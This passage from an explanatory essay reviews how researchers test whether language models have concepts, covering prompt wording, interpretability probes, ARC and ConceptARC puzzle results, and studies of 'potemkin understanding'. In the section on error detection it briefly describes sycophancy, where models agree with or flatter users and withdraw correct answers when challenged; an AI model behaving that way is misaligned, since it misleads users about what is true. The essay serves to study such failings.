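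The tester should also specify what she is testing. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a trained model alone, the same model with access to tools such as the internet, and a model and a person working together. A model that can search the web may find the original experiment during the test. If the tester rewrites the prompt until the model succeeds, she may be supplying part of the ability herself, as Hans's questioners did.

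Models also respond to small differences in wording, and they choose at random among likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. The tester should therefore vary the wording and the order of the options, and repeat each version. Repetition is easier than with animals because a model starts every new conversation in the same state, as long as the tester turns off any memory of earlier ones, while an animal has only one first trial with each item.

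More answers don't always mean more evidence. Suppose a tester writes 20 questions in five wordings each and asks every version ten times, which gives 1,000 answers. Whatever the wording, the model always gets the same 14 questions right and the other six wrong, so it scores 70 per cent. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error, which measures how far chance would typically shift the score, would be about 1.4 percentage points. But the score depends on only 20 questions, which makes the standard error about 10 points. The repeats show that the model is consistent, but the tester would need more questions to find out how widely it can apply the category.

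### Fair tests of error detection and recombination

Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test of error detection, because people usually ask it when they think an answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe sycophancy, a tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them even when the users are wrong, so a model may withdraw a right answer as readily as a wrong one. The tester should instead ask the same neutral question after every answer, such as how many points out of ten the model would bet on it, and compare the bets on right and wrong answers.

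Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street have argued that all the main ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable, and Millière and Buckner summarize their reasons. If the tester asks the model for a number, the reply varies by chance, as all its replies do. If she counts how often the model repeats an answer, the result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If she looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the next piece of text, she gets the probability of a wording rather than of a claim, so "a tree" and "it's a tree" divide the probability between them even though they make the same claim. These are serious objections to reading a number as the model's degree of belief. They matter less if the tester only wants to know whether the number is lower after wrong answers than after right ones, since she can hold the settings and the form of the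 answer constant.

Allen also requires that an animal get better at sorting because it detected its own errors. Ordinary use doesn't change the connections inside a model, so the model won't keep what it learned in one conversation for the next unless the developers train it further or the product stores notes. A fair test would therefore measure improvement later in the same conversation, on new items and without any correction from the tester.

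Recombination is the hardest of the four to test in a finished model. An experimenter can avoid showing a baboon the signs for red and square together during training, but a model's training text already combines nearly every common colour with nearly every common shape. One solution is to define several invented words in the prompt and ask about a combination of them. At least one of the words should change the effect of another, as the crosses did for the baboons, because otherwise the model might succeed just by adding up associations.

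The other solution is to train a new model on text that the experimenters control. Millière and Buckner describe training sets in which a word appears only as a subject, while the test requires it as an object. Other researchers trained models only on sentences in which the verb came right after its subject, and the models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated them. Such an experiment rules out contamination, but it shows what this type of network can learn, not what a commercial model has learned.

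Camp's condition of stimulus-independence needs adjustment too. A chatbot produces nothing until it receives some text, so it fails if the condition requires unprompted thoughts. A tester can still check whether a model takes account of something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a missing tool that a plan would need.

### A model's substitute for perception

A text-only model has no senses, so it is unclear how to apply Allen and Hauser's requirement of a representation separate from perceptual features. It doesn't help a tester to say that the model meets the requirement automatically or that the requirement doesn't apply.

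It is more useful to treat the words in the prompt as the model's counterpart of perception. A model that classes a character in a story as dead whenever words such as "funeral" or "corpse" appear is responding to vocabulary, much as the ants respond to oleic acid. To check for this, the tester can write stories in which someone has died but the usual words are missing, and others in which the words are present but nobody has died, because the characters are rehearsing a play or discussing a flat battery. Following Allen and Hauser's idea about revising evidence, the tester could also add a later sentence revealing that the doctor who pronounced a man dead was an impostor. A model with the concept should then treat the death as uncertain, without concluding that the man is alive.

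If a model takes images as well as text, the tester can check whether what it learns from one kind of input affects how it handles the other. She could show it pictures of an invented tool, tell it in words that the tool dissolves in water, then show it a picture of the tool left out in the rain and ask what will happen next. This resembles the experiments in which pigeons extended new information to a category that looked quite different.

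Writers disagree about whether images affect what a model can represent. Chen and colleagues consider the view that understanding depends partly on a system's causal history. On that view, a model that receives pictures and words plausibly understands strawberries more deeply than one that receives only words, because strawberries have influenced it in more ways. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for representing the world. On this argument, representation depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for carrying information about the world. Predicting the next word mainly selects for keeping track of words, but developers later train models on people's judgements of their replies, which can select for factual accuracy.

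One weakness of the argument is that people reward answers they think are accurate, so this training may partly select for what those people believe. But the argument does show why adding a camera wouldn't settle whether a model has concepts. A model could link each picture to a caption and have no more of a concept than a pigeon that links green shapes to food.

### Failures that come from the test

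Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Performance can exceed competence when a cue gives the answer away, and fall short of it when something unrelated gets in the way. Animal studies have many examples of the second kind, such as pigeons that could match but had found another way to get the food.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers often make two mistakes because they take people as the standard. One is to overlook auxiliary factors, which are factors other than the ability under test that can make a competent model fail. For example, a model receives text in pieces that may be whole words or parts of words, so its input doesn't directly show the individual letters of a word. Some problems also need several steps in sequence, and a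 model that must reply immediately with one word can't do them all, much as a person might fail a long calculation without pencil and paper.

The format can matter as much as the problem. When Mitchell wrote, models did far better on the grid puzzles when given the colours as numbers than when given pictures. They might therefore have failed with pictures because they misread the grid, not because they didn't grasp the concept. But the numbers might also have offered a shortcut the designer never intended, so a change of format that raises the score needs as much scrutiny as one that lowers it.

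A defender who excuses a model's failure should specify the obstacle beforehand and then remove it without giving away the answer, as with excuses about an animal's training. If the model still fails, that obstacle does not explain the failure.

The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf identify is dismissing a model's strategy because people don't use it. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar error, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model can't reason or do anything else sophisticated because it was trained to predict the next word. Knowing what shaped a system doesn't tell us everything it does. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, but it doesn't follow that leaving descendants is all people do.

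Some strategies do deserve to be dismissed, though. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and is right on 83 per cent of a test. The other multiplies half of gravity's acceleration by the time squared, ignoring air resistance, and is right on 76 per cent. If the table has entries only for one second and two seconds, the first program has no answer for one and a half seconds, while the second gives about 11 metres. The table deserves dismissal because it doesn't extend to new cases, not because people don't think that way. An unfamiliar strategy that does extend to new cases should get credit.

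### Comparing models with people

People naturally compare models with humans, but the comparison can bias the verdict in either direction. Mitchell gives the example of photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling, though the monkey's expression means terror. People can misread a fluent model in the same way, because they are used to fluent speakers who know what their words mean.

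Chen and colleagues make a similar point about examinations. A high score on the American bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because students who do well usually also have relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, could score in the top 10 per cent, but a model's score may not be linked to experience and the ability to handle new cases in the same way. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) accordingly questions the assumption that researchers should evaluate models on benchmarks made for people.

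Comparing language models with an idealized person who never makes mistakes biases the comparison against them. Buckner calls this habit anthropofabulation. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report that language models are too. If this error doesn't show that people lack the concept of a valid argument, it doesn't by itself show that models lack it. To avoid this bias, researchers should give people the same items, instructions and practice as the models, and report their errors in the same way.

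A talk posted in January 2026, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, takes a less favorable view of models. The speaker regards the tests devised for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries as tools for studying AI, and holds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. The speaker suggests that these patterns point to something in human thinking that may be essential to what we mean by "concept". That may be right, but Millière and Rathkopf's warning applies, since an unusual pattern of errors might come from an unusual way of having concepts. Errors would count most against a model if they concerned the concept itself, for example if the model defined a norp correctly and then, in the same reply, recommended a tin of soup to someone who wants to close it again. Miscounting the letters in "norp" is also a limitation, but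 it probably has little bearing on whether a model that sorts norps perfectly has the concept.

### What looking inside the model adds

Researchers who have a model's files can record and alter every number that passes through it as it processes a text. They call these numbers activations. For an activation pattern to represent something, Millière and Buckner require that it reliably carry information about the thing and that the model use this information. They illustrate the method with grammatical number:

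1. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it works on new sentences, the information is present.
2. They erase the information and see whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. In one study they did, so the model had been using it.
3. They look at a mistake the model makes unaided, such as continuing "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and check whether the probe reads the subject as plural.
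4. They shift the activations to the singular. If the model now produces "is", the mistake probably came from a wrong representation of the subject.

The last two steps could distinguish a misapplied representation from a missing one, which is very hard to do with an animal. When a pigeon pecks at celery, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it mistook the celery for a tree or has no representation of trees.

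Researchers have found internal patterns for particular things as well as for grammar. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to the name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to several languages and to photographs, and it reaches its highest activity only for that bridge. When Adly Templeton and colleagues raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influences what the model produces. It also meets part of Allen and Hauser's requirement, since it isn't tied to any one word or image.

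Probes can also mislead, because a probe may have learned to detect something other than what the researchers intended. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true, and found that they did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. Millière and Buckner suggest that such a probe may have learned to detect something like whether a sentence is simple and affirmative.

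A pattern in a model's activations can also affect behaviour without belonging to a coherent whole. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using probes, they could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they flipped a square in this internal board, the model's next moves changed to match. Later work suggested that the model relied on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method for working out the board. Someone who saw only the first results might have overestimated its grasp of the game.

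The deeper difficulty is that no measurement of activations determines what a pattern is about. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog whose brain state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. The state may represent flies, in which case its response to bees is an error, or it may represent flies-or-bees, in which case neither response is. Choosing between these interpretations requires a theory of what the state is for, and most such theories appeal to the evolution or learning that produced it. Turning up the bridge pattern makes the model describe itself wrongly, but it doesn't supply that theory.

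Chen and colleagues add that people can agree about all the facts and still disagree about what to conclude from them. People who think understanding consists in having the right internal structure will treat test scores as indirect evidence of it, while those who think it consists in abilities will treat the internal structure as indirect evidence of how far those abilities extend. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these accounts and ask only that researchers specify which one they are using. Millière and Buckner want researchers to combine careful behavioural experiments with interventions inside the model.

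The combination is most convincing when one method predicts the result of the other. For example, researchers who had found a pattern for norps could use it to predict which new containers the model would misclassify, then run the sorting test. If the model misclassified those containers but not others of similar difficulty, the pattern would explain the sorting better than a list of familiar words could.

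## How language models do at sorting and at new instances

### Whether a model's categories match people's

A reverse dictionary takes a description and gives the word for it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used one as a test of concepts, because a system that does this well has to recognize the same thing under different descriptions. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" share no important words, but the answer to both should be "moon".

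Xu and colleagues mainly tested LLaMA3-70B, which Meta had trained only to predict text. They gave it descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description for which it had to supply the word. The descriptions were of objects from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday things. The model produced the expected word for 80 per cent of the new descriptions after one example and 89 per cent after 24. Further examples helped little.

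The researchers also recorded the model's activations after it had processed each description, which gave a long list of numbers for each object. They placed each object in the category whose typical member had the most similar list. This matched the category people had chosen, such as animals or food, for 90.6 per cent of the objects. The match was 77.9 per cent with FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers. So these categories are fairly easy to recover from text, and LLaMA3-70B beat a much cruder method by about 13 percentage points.

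The match was weaker for finer judgements. Xu and colleagues used the activations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People disagree about such choices, so no method could have scored much above 68 per cent. The predictions were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also learn about these properties mostly by inference, and that their knowledge of colour differs from that of sighted people.

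Xu and colleagues, not the model, did the sorting in this experiment, using the model's activations. They acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they produce ordinary text. The 90.6 per cent therefore shows that the model contains information about human categories, but it isn't a score on a sorting test like the ones pigeons take.

The model may also have learned many of the descriptions in training, since dictionary definitions are common in text. Xu and colleagues ran a check that partly addresses this. They paired a description with a wrong label, such as a single capital letter, and then gave the model the same description again. With only that example, the model repeated the letter. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word. So it was not just copying from the prompt, though it could still have remembered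 the definition from training. Other descriptions of the same things gave similar results. Scrambling the word order made the model do worse, which suggests that it was not relying on vocabulary alone.

The earlier *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) used facts instead of people's judgements. It compared the arrangement of words inside several families of models with Wikidata, a large database of things and the relations between them. The larger models generally matched Wikidata better. For the best of them, the right entry was among the 50 nearest, out of 4,000, for more than 60 per cent of the test words. Guessing would give about 1 per cent. Christiansen and colleagues concluded that models partly understand language. That goes further than their evidence, because a model could place two words close together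 just from people often writing about them in similar ways.

### Asking in another way

If someone has one concept of a snake, it should show in whatever task they use it for. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks:

1. listing an object's features, then checking which features are true of which objects;
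2. choosing which of two things is more similar to a third;
3. rating the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

The researchers drew a map from the answers to each task, with similar things close together, and then compared the maps. People's maps agreed well, although the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from English speakers in the United States. Distances in the feature map accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the map from the second task and 84 per cent in the map from the ratings. Those two maps shared 72 per cent of their variation.

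How closely GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, matched people depended on the task. The map from its feature lists accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the people's feature map, so an experimenter who used only that task would have concluded that its concepts were very like ours. But the map from its similarity ratings accounted for only 51 per cent of the variation in the people's ratings, and for less than half of the variation in either of its own other maps.

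Some of this inconsistency may come from the test. GPT-3 had to answer at once with a single number, and a model can represent a gecko as similar to a lizard and still use a seven-point scale badly. When Suresh and colleagues had some models reason step by step before answering, the models' maps came closer to people's. But only some of those models became more consistent across tasks, and none came close to people's consistency.

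Xu and colleagues' later results are relevant here, but the team varied only the examples in the prompt, not the task. In LLaMA3-70B, the arrangement of objects after one example correlated at 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. The arrangement is therefore stable across contexts, at least while the task stays the same. A model with a stable arrangement could still answer inconsistently if its answers also depend heavily on the form of the question. Researchers could check this by giving a current model all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks and comparing each set of answers with the activations.

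*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a newer model, Llama-3.1 70B, on the describe-and-name task and four other inference tasks. It describes a "conceptual subspace", a part of the model's activations that represents the objects in an organized way. But Shani (2026) argues in *From Found to Designed* that researchers still lack criteria for telling a concept that a model really encodes from a feature that merely correlates with their measurements. One reason for caution is that only a fraction of the features researchers find in a model reappear when they repeat the training from a different random start.

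### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Everyday categories are a weak test of transfer for a language model. François Chollet's grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1), are closer to what the bees and crows had to do. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids as demonstrations. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, which may not look like the earlier ones.

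In one puzzle, which Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, use as an illustration, every grid has three rows of three cells, and each row contains one grey cell:

| | Grey cell in top row | Grey cell in middle row | Grey cell in bottom row | Rows of the second grid, from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | Right | Middle | Left | Green, yellow, red |
| The test | Right | Left | Middle | ? |

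The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row. Right gives green, middle gives yellow and left gives red, so the answer is green, red, yellow. A solver that had memorized the demonstration would give green, yellow, red. The answer counts only if every cell is correct.

The demonstrations never fully determine the rule. Michael Hodel, who wrote programs that generate new instances of the puzzles, extended this one to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. His rule fits all the demonstrations, but Beger, Yi and Mitchell point out that people would have little reason to infer it from them. The pigeons' photographs didn't fully determine a rule either. The puzzles test whether a solver settles on the rule that people find natural.

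Scores have risen quickly. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88 per cent of a different private set at its most expensive setting. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, reportedly scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

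ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments that the solver has to explore. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7 per cent with its standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it works from at each step. The Foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. The 37-point difference suggests that many of the failures with the standard software came from poor tracking of what had happened, not from an inability to find the rules. It also means that the higher score measures the model and the software together.

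### Same and different, as digits and as images

ConceptARC, the simpler set of grid puzzles from Mitchell's group, includes some about same and different. One might require the solver to keep only the objects with the same shape. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91 per cent of the whole set and GPT-4 25 per cent.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 puzzles to newer models in two formats. In one, each colour was a digit from 0 to 9, so the model received rows of numbers. In the other, it received pictures. The models could also write and run computer code. These are the percentages they solved of the 30 same/different puzzles:

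| | Digits | Images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 87 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 7 |
| People | Not tested | 68 |

With only 30 puzzles, differences of about ten points may be due to chance, but the gap between images and digits is far larger. The budgerigars that recognized a pattern of repetition in sounds but not in pictures had a similar gap. An experimenter who used only images would have concluded that o3 can barely handle sameness, and one who used only digits would have concluded that it does better than people.

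The failures with images seem to be only partly failures to grasp the rule. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words. Over all the puzzles, given as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40 per cent of cases but produced the right grid in only 29 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 24 and 6 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which could make an answer wrong even when the rule was right. But even o3 missed the intended rule in most of the puzzles, so errors of this kind explain only part of the gap.

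These models are now old, and ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues therefore generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and checked each by hand. They gave the puzzles, written as digits, to models that anyone can download. The best overall, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved 83 per cent when the concept was the centre of something, but 36 per cent for same and different and 33 per cent for counting. No model scored above 44 per cent on same and different. The study did not include the most capable commercial models.

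Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten for 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23 per cent. If the model had a 63 per cent chance of solving each grid, whatever the puzzle, it would solve all ten for only about 1 per cent of puzzles, so it did apply some rules reliably. For many other puzzles it solved some grids but not others, and may have had only part of the rule or made mistakes in applying the right one.

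Mondorf and colleagues also examined which puzzles the model grouped together. They recorded its activations at the end of the demonstrations and used them to test which of two puzzles was closer to a third. In the middle layers, a puzzle that required the same operation as the third, such as recolouring or moving objects, was closer than one that required a different operation in 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as inside and outside, the figure was 65 per cent. The model's grouping therefore resembles the designers' categories only loosely. The visible features of the grids explained little of the grouping by operation, but Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

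### Right answers from the wrong rule

When subjects can state their sorting rules in words, an experimenter can see why their answers were right, which is hidden in an animal. Beger and colleagues compared the rules that models and people stated for the ConceptARC puzzles with the rules the designers intended.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. A person and o3 both gave this rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead used the numbers that encode the colours, taking those that occurred least often and returning the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but it would fail with other colours because it depends on the order of arbitrary codes.

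Another puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the objects by size, used the colour codes to break ties, and removed the first two. This rule also fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid on the test. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

When the puzzles were in digits, about 27 per cent of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19 per cent of Claude's. For people the figure was about 7 per cent, or 9 per cent excluding rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. On raw scores, o3 did slightly better than people, with 76 per cent right on the first try against 73. If only right answers with the intended rule count, o3 solved about 55 per cent of the puzzles and people about 66 per cent, assuming that people whose rules were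 unclear had the intended rule as often as the others.

These figures are approximate. Two annotators working separately agreed on a rule's classification about 85 per cent of the time. When a model did the same puzzle three times, its rules all received the same classification only slightly more than half the time. A model may also state a rule other than the one it used, but in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers examined, the stated rule would have produced the model's grid. The people worked from images rather than digits, so nobody knows how often they would have been tempted to use the order of the digits.

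To find out whether digits help models in a way they shouldn't, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. Lewis and Mitchell similarly altered the alphabet in their letter puzzles, which lowered the GPT models' performance but not people's. Taylor Webb and colleagues had reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched people on puzzles with the ordinary alphabet.

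The grids gave a similar result with a newer model. Over two runs, GPT-5.2 solved 77 and 81 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when they were written in digits, but 63 and 67 per cent when they were written in symbols. On ARC-AGI-2 its score fell from about 23 per cent to between 13 and 17. A solver that treated the digits purely as labels should have done equally well with both. The experiment was preliminary, and the symbols may be harder for a model to process. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in symbols, so familiarity with the digits accounts for only part of its success.

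### Several uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell's *PotARCin* asks for more than the right grid. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a model also had to do five other things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out;
- decide whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

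Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right grid for 63 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles. They succeeded at all five other tasks on 21 to 58 per cent of those puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, no model succeeded at all five for more than 8 per cent.

Some of this drop is expected because a solver must pass all five tasks. A solver with an 85 per cent chance at each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The models passed all five more often than they would if the tasks were unrelated, since a puzzle that is easy in one respect tends to be easy in others. The researchers also ran most of the models at settings that limit how much they reason. They tested the new puzzles only on two or three members of their own team and kept the puzzles that at least one of them had solved, so nobody knows how many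 people would pass all five tasks.

Deciding which pairs follow the rule is a sorting test, and the wrong pairs are its near misses. Some of them came from people who had tried to solve the puzzle and made a mistake. In the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47 and 71 per cent of these human errors. When the second grid was the answer to a different instance of the puzzle, they accepted between 3 and 24 per cent. The models therefore usually rejected a mismatched pair, but often accepted one that followed a similar rule. Accepting a wrong pair may occasionally have been reasonable, because a pair that breaks the intended rule can still fit another rule that explains the demonstrations.

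Beger and colleagues also found that models can write a correct program for a rule and then contradict it in another task. Each task began in a new conversation, so the model could not see the program it had written. A person who had forgotten their earlier answer might also be inconsistent.

### By the standards for pigeons, monkeys and bees

The bees had an even chance of guessing right, but a guess will almost never solve an ARC puzzle, since there are a billion ways to fill a grid of only nine cells with ten colours. A model that solves a third of a set of new puzzles has done far better than chance. If doing better than chance on new items is enough for a concept in the lenient sense, as it was for D'Amato and Van Sant's monkeys, then models have many such concepts.

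Models do less well by Katz and Wright's stricter standard of full transfer. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31 per cent on the new ones. A pigeon with these scores would show partial transfer at most. But some of the new puzzles may have been harder than the originals, which was not true of the pigeons' new pictures. The new counting puzzles, for example, required the solver to draw the count over the original grid.

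More examples helped the pigeons to transfer, and they also helped a small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, the network solved all ten test grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24, it did so for 58 per cent, more than any of the large models, which had only three. A failure after three demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a system can't learn the rule. However, the experiment didn't test the small network on puzzles with rules it had never trained on.

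Nobody knows whether the crows passed by using the shortcut Vonk described. Researchers do know that models use shortcuts, and roughly how often. The evidence about models is therefore better than the evidence about crows, though less favorable. In ConceptARC, it is most reasonable to credit a model with the concept when it gave both the right answer and the rule the designers intended.

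## Whether language models notice when they misapply a concept

Some of the models in Beger and colleagues' study solved grid puzzles using the wrong rule. A model can also state the right rule and then break it. Examiners seldom worry about this in people, because a student who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that examiners can treat a good explanation as evidence of understanding only because people misunderstand things in regular ways, and that we shouldn't assume language models do too.

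### Why a few questions are enough for people

A complete test of whether someone understands haikus would cover every poem they could read or write, but teachers ask only a question or two. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will say so when defining a haiku and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes, so one well-chosen question exposes it.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X contain every text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation *f* labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f** is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest set of texts S for which this holds:

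if *f* is in F_h, and *f*(x) = *f**(x) for every x in S, then *f* = *f**

A person who gets the keystone right can't have any of the misunderstandings that people have. But somebody, or something, could have a different one:

| Interpretation | Gives the right definition | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mistake people make | No | No | Yes |
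| A mistake people don't make | Yes | No | Yes |

Asking for the definition reveals the misunderstanding of the student in the second row, but not that of the model in the third. Exams written for people are therefore valid for models if every way a model could interpret a concept is one a person could too. Otherwise, a model can pass without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

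### Defining a concept and using it

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku, nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined the concept. It then had to use it in three ways:

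- deciding whether something was an example of it;
- writing an example that met some extra requirements;
- editing something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and failed 40 per cent of both the writing tasks and the editing tasks. The study reports the classification error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that guessing scores 1.

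GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to write in that scheme, its lines didn't rhyme. When asked, it seemed to recognize that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had one mistaken idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in separate queries, whether each item it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering, did so in about 2 per cent.

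A further procedure starts from an ordinary exam question. One example went like this:

1. The question asked what two people are to each other if they share great-grandparents but not grandparents. Claude answered correctly that they are second cousins.
2. Claude then had to write a related question and answer it. In its question, two people at a family reunion discover that the father's grandfather of one and the mother's grandfather of the other were brothers. Its answer was third cousins.
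3. In a separate query, Claude had to judge whether that answer was correct, and it disagreed with itself.

The answer was right. A father's grandfather is a great-grandfather, and brothers have the same parents, so these people share great-great-grandparents, one generation further back than second cousins do. Claude applied the concept correctly when writing the answer but wrongly when judging it, so its disagreement was a false alarm.

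### Objections to the study

Across the models, this last procedure found errors in 31 per cent of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call the figure a lower bound, because the procedure misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But the figure may also include mistakes in judging, since the model both writes and judges each answer. The judge was also instructed to pass an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so it might have rejected a right answer over a detail unrelated to the concept.

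A critic on the forum LessWrong objects in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that the study has no human baseline. Students also memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they selected those examples. Their better reply is a simulation in which they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it classified several examples correctly as well as defining the concept. Its later answers improved only modestly.

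The critic also thinks that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, so they halve every figure. But the study doubled only the rates for tasks with a 50 per cent chance of guessing right, so the 40 per cent for writing and editing is the actual, undoubled error rate. The critic still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, and doubts that people would do as poorly.

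Some of the labels are open to dispute. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority verdict of three psychologists on whether the writer showed a given bias. A model that disagrees with two of the three psychologists may still understand the bias. All seven models classified the bias examples less accurately than the game theory examples, where the answer can be calculated. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41 per cent of the bias examples and 9 per cent of the game theory examples.

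The writing task also tested whether the models could follow unrelated instructions. In a symmetric game, payoffs depend on the moves and not on who makes them. One requirement for writing these games was that every number in the payoff table be different, across both players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two players who make the same move in a symmetric game get the same payoff. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory but misclassified only 18 per cent of the examples.

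None of this explains away the whole gap, but it makes its size uncertain. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the gap differently. It suggests that a model's understanding can rest on several groups of mechanisms, each sufficient for some task, so testing whether the model uses its understanding consistently across tasks measures how well it has integrated them. A model might then define haikus with one mechanism and write them with another. That may well describe how models work, but such a model resembles the bee with two separate capacities for yellow. Concepts have to be reusable, so a grasp of haikus that works only in definitions isn't a concept.

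### Agreeing with one's own earlier output

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) gave ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, twelve kinds of test covering 491 concepts. In each test, a model had to produce something with a specified property and then judge whether its output had that property. In one, the model had to change a multiple-choice question so that every original option became wrong, for example by turning 3 + 5 into 3 + 15, and add "none of the above" as an option. It then had to solve the new question.

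The scores allow for chance:

score = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

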